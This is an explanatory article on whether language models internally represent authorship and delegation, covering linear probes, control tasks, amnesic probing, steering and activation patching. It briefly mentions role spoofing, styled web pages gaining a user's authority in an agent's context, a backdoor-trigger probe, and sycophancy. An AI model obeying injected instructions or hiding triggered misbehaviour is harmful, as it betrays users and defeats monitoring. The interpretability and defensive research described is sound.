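# Do trained neural networks represent authorship and delegation internally? What probing and mechanistic analysis show

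## What would it mean for a network to represent authorship or delegation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable weights, organised in layers that each transform the output of the layer before. In end-to-end training, an optimisation procedure adjusts all the weights together so that the network does better on one objective, such as predicting the next piece of a text. Nobody writes a variable into the network for any particular fact about its input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn.

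Some neural networks do have hand-built variables. A concept bottleneck model passes its computation through a layer of concepts that its designers chose in advance, so anyone can read the value of each one. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that several research groups have proposed adding "role embeddings" to language models. These vectors mark every token of a conversation with its source. The standard language model design has no such component. A model with that design may still behave as if it could tell its own words from someone else's, or its own work from work it handed to a search engine. Whether anything inside the network corresponds to that distinction is an empirical question.

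### The parts of a language model

Current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each token position it keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at a single position. Leaving out a normalisation step, the update at layer ℓ is

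h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The vector at any layer is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added so far. If an early layer adds the information that a token belongs to a user message, later layers can still use it. The numbers a network computes at a given layer and position are its activations. The simplest way they could represent a distinction is as a direction, which is a vector in activation space. For example, the model's own messages might lie towards one end of that direction and other people's towards the other.

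A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on text laid out as a sequence of messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that both kinds of model continue a sequence of tokens. The model receives the conversation as one string, in which special tokens open and close each message and a role tag names its source. The usual tags are system, user and assistant, and Hugging Face's *a smol course* also lists tool, for the results of external programs. If the string lacks the tokens that open an assistant message, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

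### Why behaviour does not settle the question

Suppose a network has to give each message a caution score of *o* + *i*, where *o* is 1 if the message comes from outside and 0 otherwise, and *i* is 1 if it contains an instruction and 0 otherwise. Three networks, each with two hidden units, compute this score exactly. Network A stores *o* in one unit and *i* in the other, and its output adds them. Network B stores the sum in one unit and leaves the other at zero. Network C stores the sum in one unit and *o* in the other, but its output uses only the sum.

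| Message | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | Hidden units of C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, no instruction | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Own, with instruction | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Outside, no instruction | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Outside, with instruction | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 2 |

The networks give the same score for every possible message, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. Network A has a unit for the source, and switching that unit from 1 to 0 lowers the score by one point. In network B, the two middle rows produce the same hidden state, so nothing downstream could recover which message came from outside. In network C, the source can be read from the second unit without error, but overwriting that unit doesn't change any answer. The source affects C's score only through the first unit, where it has already been combined with the instruction.

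The example generalises to larger networks. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed two-layer linear networks of this type, whose output is W₂W₁x for an input x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden layer but not the output. (Networks A and C differ by such a Q. Network B also discards a part of the input that the score does not need.) Braun and colleagues could even pick weights for which the hidden states of the items in a learning task trace the outline of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy. They also found that robustness to noise in the weights forces a network towards representations that mirror its task, whereas robustness to noisy inputs and low error on new data do not. Training conditions may therefore narrow the range of possible representations more than the requirement to give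 correct answers does.

A similar result holds for networks with feedback. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares a recurrent network, whose units feed back to one another, with a chain in which signals only move forward. The two have the same input–output law at the moment of response, but a measure of integration among the units is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Every recurrent network has such a feed-forward counterpart for any chosen response time.

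Chat models offer a less exact but more practical version of the problem. A model can determine a message's role by finding the most recent genuine message marker and reading the role tag after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that it could also guess the role from content, since short instructions mostly come from users and structured data mostly comes from tools. Both methods give nearly the same results on ordinary conversations, so ordinary training data does little to favour one over the other. Unlike the three toy networks, the two methods give different answers on unusual inputs, such as a tool result that reads like a user's request. Well-chosen behavioural tests can therefore show which cues a model responds to, but not whether those cues feed a single internal variable for the source or affect the output separately.

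### Three senses of authorship

The word "authorship" covers several relations between a model and a text, and they can come apart. In what follows, "mine" and "I" are shorthand for these relations and imply nothing about experience, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise set aside in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*

*The context labels the message as the model's.* In this sense, a message counts as the model's own if it is in an assistant slot, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues study this sense by placing the same text in an assistant, user or system message, and they note that text in the assistant role need not have come from the model. For example, developers often prefill the start of a reply, such as the opening characters of a data format, and let the model continue.

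*The text resembles what I write.* This sense concerns vocabulary, layout, length and, more exactly, how probable the text is under the model's own predictions. It applies even to text without role tags. A model can correctly detect the resemblance and still be wrong about who wrote the text, because a person can imitate the model's style and a related model may share it.

To represent "I chose these words", a network would have to represent a fact about history, namely that the tokens came from its own predictions in this conversation. A transformer computes its activations from the tokens in its context, so the activations are the same if someone else inserts the same tokens at the same place. Any internal sign of authorship would therefore have to depend on how well the words fit the predictions the model computed just before them. That sign could not reveal an insertion made up of exactly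 the words the model considered most likely.

These senses of authorship can diverge. If a developer prefills a reply in an odd dialect, the message has the assistant label, but the model didn't choose the words and would be unlikely to write them. If a user pastes in an essay that the model wrote last week, the message has the user label, but the text resembles the model's writing and the model chose the words in an earlier conversation. An experiment that compares ordinary assistant messages with ordinary user messages varies label, style and history together, so a difference between the two sets could reflect any of them.

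### Four parts of delegation

Delegation needs the same care. For example, a user might ask when the next train to Leeds leaves, and the assistant can make a tool call, which is an output that triggers an external program to do part of the task.

A model may compute something that amounts to *judging that help is needed* because neither its weights nor the conversation can supply the answer. This can happen even when no tool is available, and the model might then refuse or guess. *Deciding to hand the task over* is separate. A model can call a search engine by default, even for a fact it would have given correctly without one, and it can answer a question directly despite low confidence. A network that represented only its own uncertainty would therefore not represent the decision to delegate, although the two will often be correlated.

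*Remembering that the result came from elsewhere* begins once the timetable is in the context. At first it overlaps with authorship by label, because a tool tag marks the result. The overlap ends when the model writes the departure time in its own reply. The time then appears in an assistant message even though it came from the search engine, so a model that tracked only role tags would no longer represent where it came from.

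In *acting on another's behalf*, somebody has delegated to the model, and the relevant distinction is whose wishes its current action serves. Developers train agents to follow an instruction hierarchy, which Edelman and colleagues describe as ranking sources when instructions conflict, with the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything in a tool's output. To follow it, the model needs some way to tell who gave each instruction, but it could either keep a lasting record of whom it serves or guess anew at each instruction.

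### Four claims of rising strength

Saying that a network "represents" any of these distinctions can mean several things. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the meanings into representations as information, as usable and as used. They do not rank the three, because each serves a different kind of research. But showing that a network represents authorship or delegation takes more evidence in some of these senses than in others.

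The weakest claim is that *behaviour differs*. Testing it requires inputs that match in everything except the distinction of interest. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong statement in a model's reasoning. In other runs, they also repeated it word for word in a user message, a tool result or a memory block. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the model explicitly corrected the statement significantly more often under at least one of these outside labels, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The comparison changes more than the label, because the model also sees the statement a second time, in a separate message. When the researchers tested the boundary around the statement and the role tag separately in one model, both contributed. Because the researchers had planted the statement, the effect concerns how it was labelled, not the model's choice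 of words.

The next claim is that the distinction is *decodable*, meaning that a simple classifier, usually a linear probe, can predict it from the activations. This requires more than the presence of information. Baker and colleagues note that the signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity, but a simple readout could not extract it without much further processing. Evidence for decodability has to come from examples that were not used to fit the probe, and it applies only to the setting tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a claim is well defined only for a stated model, location in the network, definition of the feature and dataset. Its example of dependence on the dataset is a set of word vectors called GloVe, which solved 75% of the analogies in one test through simple vector arithmetic but fewer than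 30% in a larger one. Network C passes any test of decodability, and so, trivially, does a transformer at the position of the role tag itself, where the token alone is enough to predict the answer.

A stronger claim is that the network *uses* the distinction. To support it, researchers have to alter the activations and see the output change as predicted. If they give a model's own message the internal mark of a user message, the model should respond to it as if the user had written it, and should still do arithmetic as well as before. An effect alone doesn't show what the activations represent. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and drives the strike at prey, but Baker and colleagues report that exactly what its activity represents is still disputed.

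*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed for language models in 2023. They require that activations carry information about a property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the activations be capable of misrepresenting the property. For authorship, the last criterion means that the internal state can take its "mine" value on a text somebody else wrote, with a matching error in behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) links this criterion to intervention, on the grounds that if a state can be wrong, a researcher can make it wrong. However, *Representation in large language models* holds that misrepresentation alone explains nothing, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant where the representation is a belief. It is still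 useful as a practical test, because forged and mislabelled messages are easy to construct.

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes them less general, which is a serious problem for authorship. A network might rely on one set of cues when a user asks who wrote a message and on an unrelated set when it weighs conflicting instructions. Each set would count as used, but neither would be a representation of authorship in general. The strongest claim is therefore that the same internal variable serves several tasks and is not just a correlate of authorship, such as style or length. In the toy example, network B could never meet this standard, because its hidden layer lacks the information needed to report the source as well as the score. Training on both tasks would rule out such a network.

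Evidence for a shared variable has to come from transfer. Li and colleagues find the directions along which the network's representation of a text differs when the text appears in an assistant message rather than a user message. They edit those directions during a game in which the right move depends on who wrote a message, though no question mentions authorship. Ruling out correlates also requires changing the label while holding the wording fixed, and changing the style while holding the label fixed.

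The difference between a shared variable and a correlate matters for agents, which are language models that read and act over many steps. An agent's context mixes its own earlier output with user requests, tool results and web pages in one stream of tokens. If the network gives an instruction the user's authority based only on its style, a web page in the right style can acquire that authority. If a single variable tracks the source, developers could monitor it directly, though an error in that variable would affect every decision that depends on it.

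## What does a probe show, and what can it not show?

To test whether a distinction is decodable, researchers run a trained network on labelled examples, record its activations, and fit a linear probe to predict the labels from them, keeping the network's weights fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies of word vectors in 2015 and of image networks in 2016. End-to-end training was part of the early motivation. Neural translation systems lacked the explicit grammar components of older systems, so researchers wanted to know how much grammar the neural systems had learned anyway.

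### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

Suppose the label *y* is 1 for a message the model wrote and 0 for a message a person wrote. For each message *i*, the researcher picks a layer and a token position and stores the activation vector found there, hᵢ. The probe consists of a weight vector w, with one number for each coordinate of the activation, and an offset b. It assigns the message a probability of being the model's:

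pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·hᵢ + b))).

Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the logistic loss,

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖².

If w·h + b is 2, the probability that the model wrote the message is 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the model did write it and 2.13 if a person did, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidental patterns in the training data. The fitted w is a direction in activation space. Some studies skip the optimisation and use the difference between the mean activations of the two classes as the direction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) does this to separate test prompts from ordinary ones.

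Activation vectors often have thousands of coordinates, so a probe can fit a few hundred examples perfectly even when the labels are random. It should be tested on held-out examples from separate conversations, because messages in one conversation share a topic and vocabulary. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further and leaves entire types of scenario out of training.

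A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the layer and token position it reads. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), probes for the sentiment of film reviews reached about 90% accuracy at middle and late layers but 75% at an early one. For one model, accuracy also fell from 87% at the prompt to 75% at the twentieth token of the reply. Reporting the best score from many layers inflates the result unless researchers choose the layer on separate data. The study of evaluation awareness fitted 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six datasets, and used a single benchmark to select six of them for further testing.

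Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is hard to interpret when one class is much larger. Take 900 messages from people and 100 from the model. A probe that always answers "person" is 90% accurate. A probe that finds 60 of the model's messages and wrongly flags 40 of the others is 92% accurate, which sounds like almost no improvement. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts, namely true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

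MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

It is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. The first probe scores 0 by convention, and the second scores (60·860 − 40·40)/90,000, or 0.56.

Both measures depend on the threshold at which the probe switches its answer, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen message from the model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen message from a person, and guessing gives 0.5. A probe with a good AUROC can therefore still misclassify many messages if its threshold is badly set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset of harmful and harmless requests did not carry over to another.

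### A probe that detects length

In a hypothetical experiment, a model and a group of people each write 1,000 answers. The model's answers average 300 words and the people's 200, with a standard deviation of 50 words in each group. One direction in the activations tracks length. A probe that finds this direction and divides the texts at 250 words correctly identifies the source of 84% of them. It scores the same on new answers from the same sources, because those differ in length too.

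To repair the experiment, the researcher gives the model and the people the same questions and keeps only pairs of answers with nearly equal length. The original probe, which relied on length, can no longer distinguish the two groups. Suppose the activations also weakly encode style, on which the groups differ by 0.4 standard deviations. A new probe fitted to the matched pairs can detect that difference.

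| Probe | Test texts | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to original texts | Original | 84% | 0.92 |
| Fitted to original texts | Matched | 50% | 0.50 |
| Fitted to matched texts | Matched | 58% | 0.61 |

With 400 test texts, the standard error of the accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points, so 58% is clearly better than guessing. But it supports a much smaller claim than 84% did, and the remaining signal could still come from punctuation or layout, because matching removes only the differences the researcher thought of. If the question is about the message's label, researchers can use a stricter design that puts the same words under different role tags.

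Researchers who can't match their texts can measure how well a classifier does using only the suspected shortcuts. The evaluation-awareness study compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) instead used a second network as the baseline. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would lead that model to give an unusual kind of response, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.87. An identical probe on a small model that never gave such responses reached 0.72, because the prompts that led to them tended to be more ambiguous. For authorship, any score that a probe reaches on an unrelated model's activations must come from information in the text that is available to any reader. A higher score on the activations of the model that wrote the text may reflect something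 specific to that model, but it may also arise because a larger network analyses the same text in more detail.

A common check, shuffling a probe's training labels, can rule out a faulty fitting procedure but not a confound. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applied it to probes for correct medical answers, and the average AUROC fell from between 0.71 and 0.77 to 0.49. This drop doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the real probes detect correctness and no spurious structure, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any confound. In the invented experiment, it would reduce the length probe to guessing too. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a better version for probes on word categories, shuffling labels only among tokens of similar length, frequency and type. The shuffled data then keep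 those confounds, so a real probe has to score higher than the confounds alone would allow.

Balanced labels can also stop a probe from learning a confound. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on four classes, balanced against confounding properties of the answers, beat ordinary two-class probes in five of six tests on new datasets. On the original data, the two-class probes did as well or better in two of the three models. The two kinds of probe also used different token positions, so the differences in performance may not come from balancing alone. An equivalent dataset for authorship would have equal numbers of short and long texts from each author.

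### How much of the score comes from the probe?

A probe is trained, so it can learn a task that the network never learned. If the activations preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any function of that input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition every time. No network could have learned these tags from language, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

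| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large non-linear probe look equally good on the real tags, but the non-linear probe can memorise nearly any tags. Accuracy and selectivity also rank ELMo's layers differently, with the first layer slightly higher on accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%) and the second higher on selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech.

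*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a probe's success on random tags may not come from the probe alone. If the activations identify each word, they already contain what the control task requires. Belinkov also points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted control tasks to test whether probes rely on position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run, and states from early in the reasoning work more often. One control therefore gives every state at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC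 of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. Conversations need a similar control, because the user and assistant usually alternate and a probe could learn to count turns.

Another way to account for the probe's effort is to measure how many bits it takes to communicate the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. With K classes, the first block of t₁ labels costs t₁ log₂ K bits. Both of them then train a probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. The total is

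L = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ pⱼ(next block of labels | activations),

where pⱼ is the probe trained on the first j blocks.

Suppose each of 1,000 messages has two possible authors, and a probe needs 100 examples before it gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode and the other 900 take 0.15 bits each, about 237 bits in total. If a probe needs 800 examples to reach the same probability, the total is about 830 bits, although its final accuracy is the same. A short code means that the labels follow a regularity that is easy to find in the activations.

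Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large non-linear probe. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code was much longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). Across ten probe designs for this layer, code length ranked the two tasks correctly every time, while accuracy did so only twice.

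Neither method would have exposed the length probe. Length is easy to learn, so the code would be short and selectivity would probably be high. Both methods measure how much the probe had to learn, but they don't test whether the labels stand for what the researcher intends.

### Networks that learned nothing

A probe can often recover a good deal from an untrained network, because the activations still depend on the input when the weights are random. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a version whose contextual layers were untrained. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on the untrained version and 96.6% on the second layer of the trained one. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained version. Voita and Titov found a clearer gap in code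 length than in accuracy. For one layer, the code took 192 kilobits with trained weights and 294 with random weights, while accuracy was 97.8% and 95.7%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Under standard statistics, activity in some brain regions seemed to predict social emotions. The paper reports similar artefacts in AI interpretability, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis about how the network computes. For authorship, an untrained transformer is a natural comparison. It receives the same role tags and words as a trained one, so a probe may separate messages by source before the network has learned anything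 about sources.

### Linear probes, non-linear probes and failed probes

A linear probe can still miss information that the network has. Suppose a network represents the source of a message as a single number, with −1 for the user, 0 for the model and +1 for a tool. No single threshold separates the model's messages from the rest, so a linear probe can't identify them. The network's next layer could do so easily, because its units are non-linear.

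Stronger probes have the opposite fault, because they can combine facts that the network itself may never have combined. For example, a network might store only two facts about each message in a conversation where the user and assistant alternate: whether the message's position is odd and whether the user spoke first. The message belongs to the assistant when exactly one of these is true, which is an exclusive or (XOR). If all four combinations are equally common, the best logistic probe assigns a probability of 0.5 to every message. A probe with a small hidden layer can reach 100% accuracy by computing the XOR itself.

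Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. But processing a text cannot add information about who wrote it, so the raw text always contains at least as much of that information as the activations do. We would therefore learn little about the network from a probe of unlimited power. Barez and colleagues cite an extreme case, a 2025 result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model of the researcher's choice. They recommend simple probes by default and extra caution when only a non-linear one succeeds.

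In many recent experiments, the choice between linear and non-linear probes makes little difference. The film-review study found the two within about two percentage points of each other in nearly every comparison, and in the medical study a non-linear probe raised AUROC by an average of 0.04. It is less clear whether the choice matters for factual correctness. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, small non-linear probes beat linear ones in five of six tests on new datasets. The paper leaves open whether the non-linear probes extract a signal that the model computed or compute something like an XOR themselves.

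A probe can have low accuracy even when the network has the information, because the probe may be too simple, the training set too small, or the layer and position wrong. Early studies often took low accuracy to mean that the network lacked the information, an inference that Barez and colleagues list as an inappropriate use of probing. Low accuracy is stronger evidence that the information is missing if the same kind of probe, trained on the same amount of data, finds other properties of similar difficulty at the same layer and position. Even then, it shows only that the information is not easy to extract there.

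### Moving to new data

A probe that has found the intended distinction should keep working when incidental features change. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known failure. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to tell whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes can fail on simple negations, which suggests they had detected something that merely accompanied truth in the training statements. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 38% drop in performance when probes for language learners' proficiency were tested on new collections of texts, and attributes it to features such as language and topic.

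Success on one difficult test may not be enough to show that a probe detects more than wording. *Linear Probes Transfer* trained probes to recognise harmful requests and compared them with classifiers that saw only the words. The probes were clearly better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. An authorship probe needs the same kind of test, with human-written texts that sound like the model and model-written texts that don't.

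A probe's success or failure on new data can still be misleading. If a model writes longer answers than people do in every dataset, a probe that detects only length will transfer well. If a probe fails on new data, the network may encode authorship differently there, or the probe may never have detected authorship.

### Information that the network does not need

Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe could still tell past from present in the sentence vectors of networks trained on this set, with 78% to 83% accuracy. Accuracy was almost the same for networks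 trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started the word vectors from random values, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64% but was again about equal for the two training sets. They also built an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. Probes detected the *c* well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. These networks resemble network C in the earlier example, which stored the source of a message without using it. A language model may likewise encode who wrote a text because authorship helped it predict words during pretraining, even if it doesn't use that information to answer a user.

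Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the limit of probing in terms of causal inference. A probe estimates an association between activations and a label, and no amount of such evidence can establish what changing the activations would do. For some purposes the association is enough. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A simple probe distinguished triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 0.99, which is useful for monitoring whether or not the model uses the direction the probe found.

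To go beyond association, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information that a probe had found and watched the network's behaviour. For a probe with direction w, the removal replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which leaves nothing along w. Because other directions may carry the same information, they fitted a new probe to the result, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe did no better than naming the most common class. They applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides, and measured how often its final layer still gave the right word. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

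| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common class, yet removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal (rank correlation 0.09).

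This method has its own limits. Removing the detailed part of speech took out 585 directions, and the random control shows that removing that many does much damage by itself. The removed directions may also encode other properties that correlate with the target. The procedure deletes only what a linear probe can detect, so a code like the −1, 0, +1 example could survive.

A null result is no easier to interpret. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. When they hid the word to be predicted and removed the boundary information from middle layers instead, predictions got worse. Later layers can also rebuild deleted information. When the word was visible and the researchers removed its broad part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered it, losing only 6 to 13 percentage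 points of accuracy.

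## How do researchers test whether the network uses what a probe finds?

To test whether a network uses a distinction that a probe can read, researchers change the activations partway through a run, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the output with that of an unedited run. Amnesic probing deletes directions from the activations, while other methods add a vector to them or replace them with values from another run.

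### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations. Researchers often build the vector from pairs of inputs that differ in the property of interest, such as the same message under an assistant tag and a user tag. For each pair *i*, they record the activations hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ at one layer and take the mean difference,

d = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

Researchers can add a steering vector d to the activation h at a chosen layer, replacing h with h + c·d/‖d‖, where c sets the strength. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built such a vector to make the language model Qwen3-14B less likely to tell users what they want to hear. The vector changed their measure of this behaviour by 4.2 points, and the reversed vector changed it by −3.9. Researchers have also used steering vectors to change whether a model claims to have written a text and whether it calls a tool.

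Successful steering proves that a direction can drive a behaviour, but the network may not normally rely on that direction. For example, a unit could be strongly connected to the output but stay at zero on every input the network receives. Steering along this unit would change the answer every time, even though the unit normally contributes nothing. A more common case is the direction in the last layer that raises the score of the word "yes". A model steered along it will say yes when asked whether it wrote a message, but also when asked most other yes-or-no questions.

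To show that a network relies on what a probe finds, researchers have to remove or replace something the network computed itself. For this reason, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) treats tests on an injected vector as evidence of what a direction represents, and uses the removal of directions as evidence of what the model relies on.

### Ablation and activation patching

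Ablation overwrites activations with uninformative values, either zeros (zero ablation) or the average over a dataset (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Both methods remove everything the activations carried. At the end of a message, that includes the message's topic and language as well as its source, and losing any of these could change the model's answer about who wrote the message.

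Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces activations with those from a similar input. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the network on the first and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the network on the second prompt, replacing the activations at a chosen layer and position with the saved ones, and measures how far the output moves towards the first prompt's output. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the difference between the prompts affects the output.

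The choice of the first prompt, called the donor, determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Substituting activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, and substituting activations from an Italian translation shows where it handles the language. For authorship, a donor with the same words under a different role tag isolates the effect of the tag, while a donor with the same tag but a different style tests the effect of style.

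Patching a signal out tests whether it is necessary for a behavior, and patching it in tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a model claims to have written a message only if both the role tag and the style indicate that it did. Copying the tag signal from a user's message into the model's own message removes the claim. Copying the tag signal from the model's message into the user's message doesn't create a claim, because the user's message still lacks the right style. If either signal were enough by itself, the first patch would leave the claim in place and the second would create one.

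Removing a component can also make its role look smaller than it is, because in some networks a later component takes over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

### Exchanging a few coordinates

Patching a whole activation vector transfers every difference between the two runs. To test particular directions, researchers exchange only the coordinates along them. Let x be the activation in the current run and y the activation at the same layer and position in the donor run, both written as row vectors. The columns of the matrix B are the chosen directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The edit is

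x ← x + (y − x)BBᵀ.

Here (y − x)B measures how far the two runs differ along each direction, and multiplying by Bᵀ turns those differences back into a vector in activation space.

If x = (2, 1, 6), y = (9, 2, 1) and B has the single column b = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the coordinate along b is 2 for x and 7 for y, so the edit adds 5b = (3, 4, 0) to x and gives (5, 5, 6). The new vector has y's coordinate along b, since 0.6·5 + 0.8·5 = 7. Its coordinates along the other two directions, (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), stay at x's values, −1 and 6. Adding (0, 0, 1) as a second column of B would give (5, 5, 1). Adding (−0.8, 0.6, 0) as a third would give y itself, which is ordinary patching.

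To express the effect as a share, researchers compare it with the gap between two unedited conditions. Let m be the rate at which a model says that it wrote a message. Removal gives the model's own message the coordinates of a user message, and installation does the opposite. Then

necessity = (m_own − m_removed) / (m_own − m_user),

sufficiency = (m_installed − m_user) / (m_own − m_user).

In a hypothetical example, the model claims to have written 80% of its own messages and 5% of user messages, a gap of 75 points. If removal lowers the first rate to 20%, necessity is 60/75, or 80%. If installation raises the second rate to 35%, sufficiency is 30/75, or 40%. These results would suggest that the model depends heavily on these coordinates but also needs other signals to claim a message as its own. Either share can exceed 100% if an edit moves a rate past the other condition's original rate,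 and both become unstable when the gap is small.

The shares also depend on the scale of m. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise that token's probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. They generally prefer to measure the difference between the logits of two answers, but an edit that damages the model indiscriminately also shrinks this difference.

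### Controls that make an edit informative

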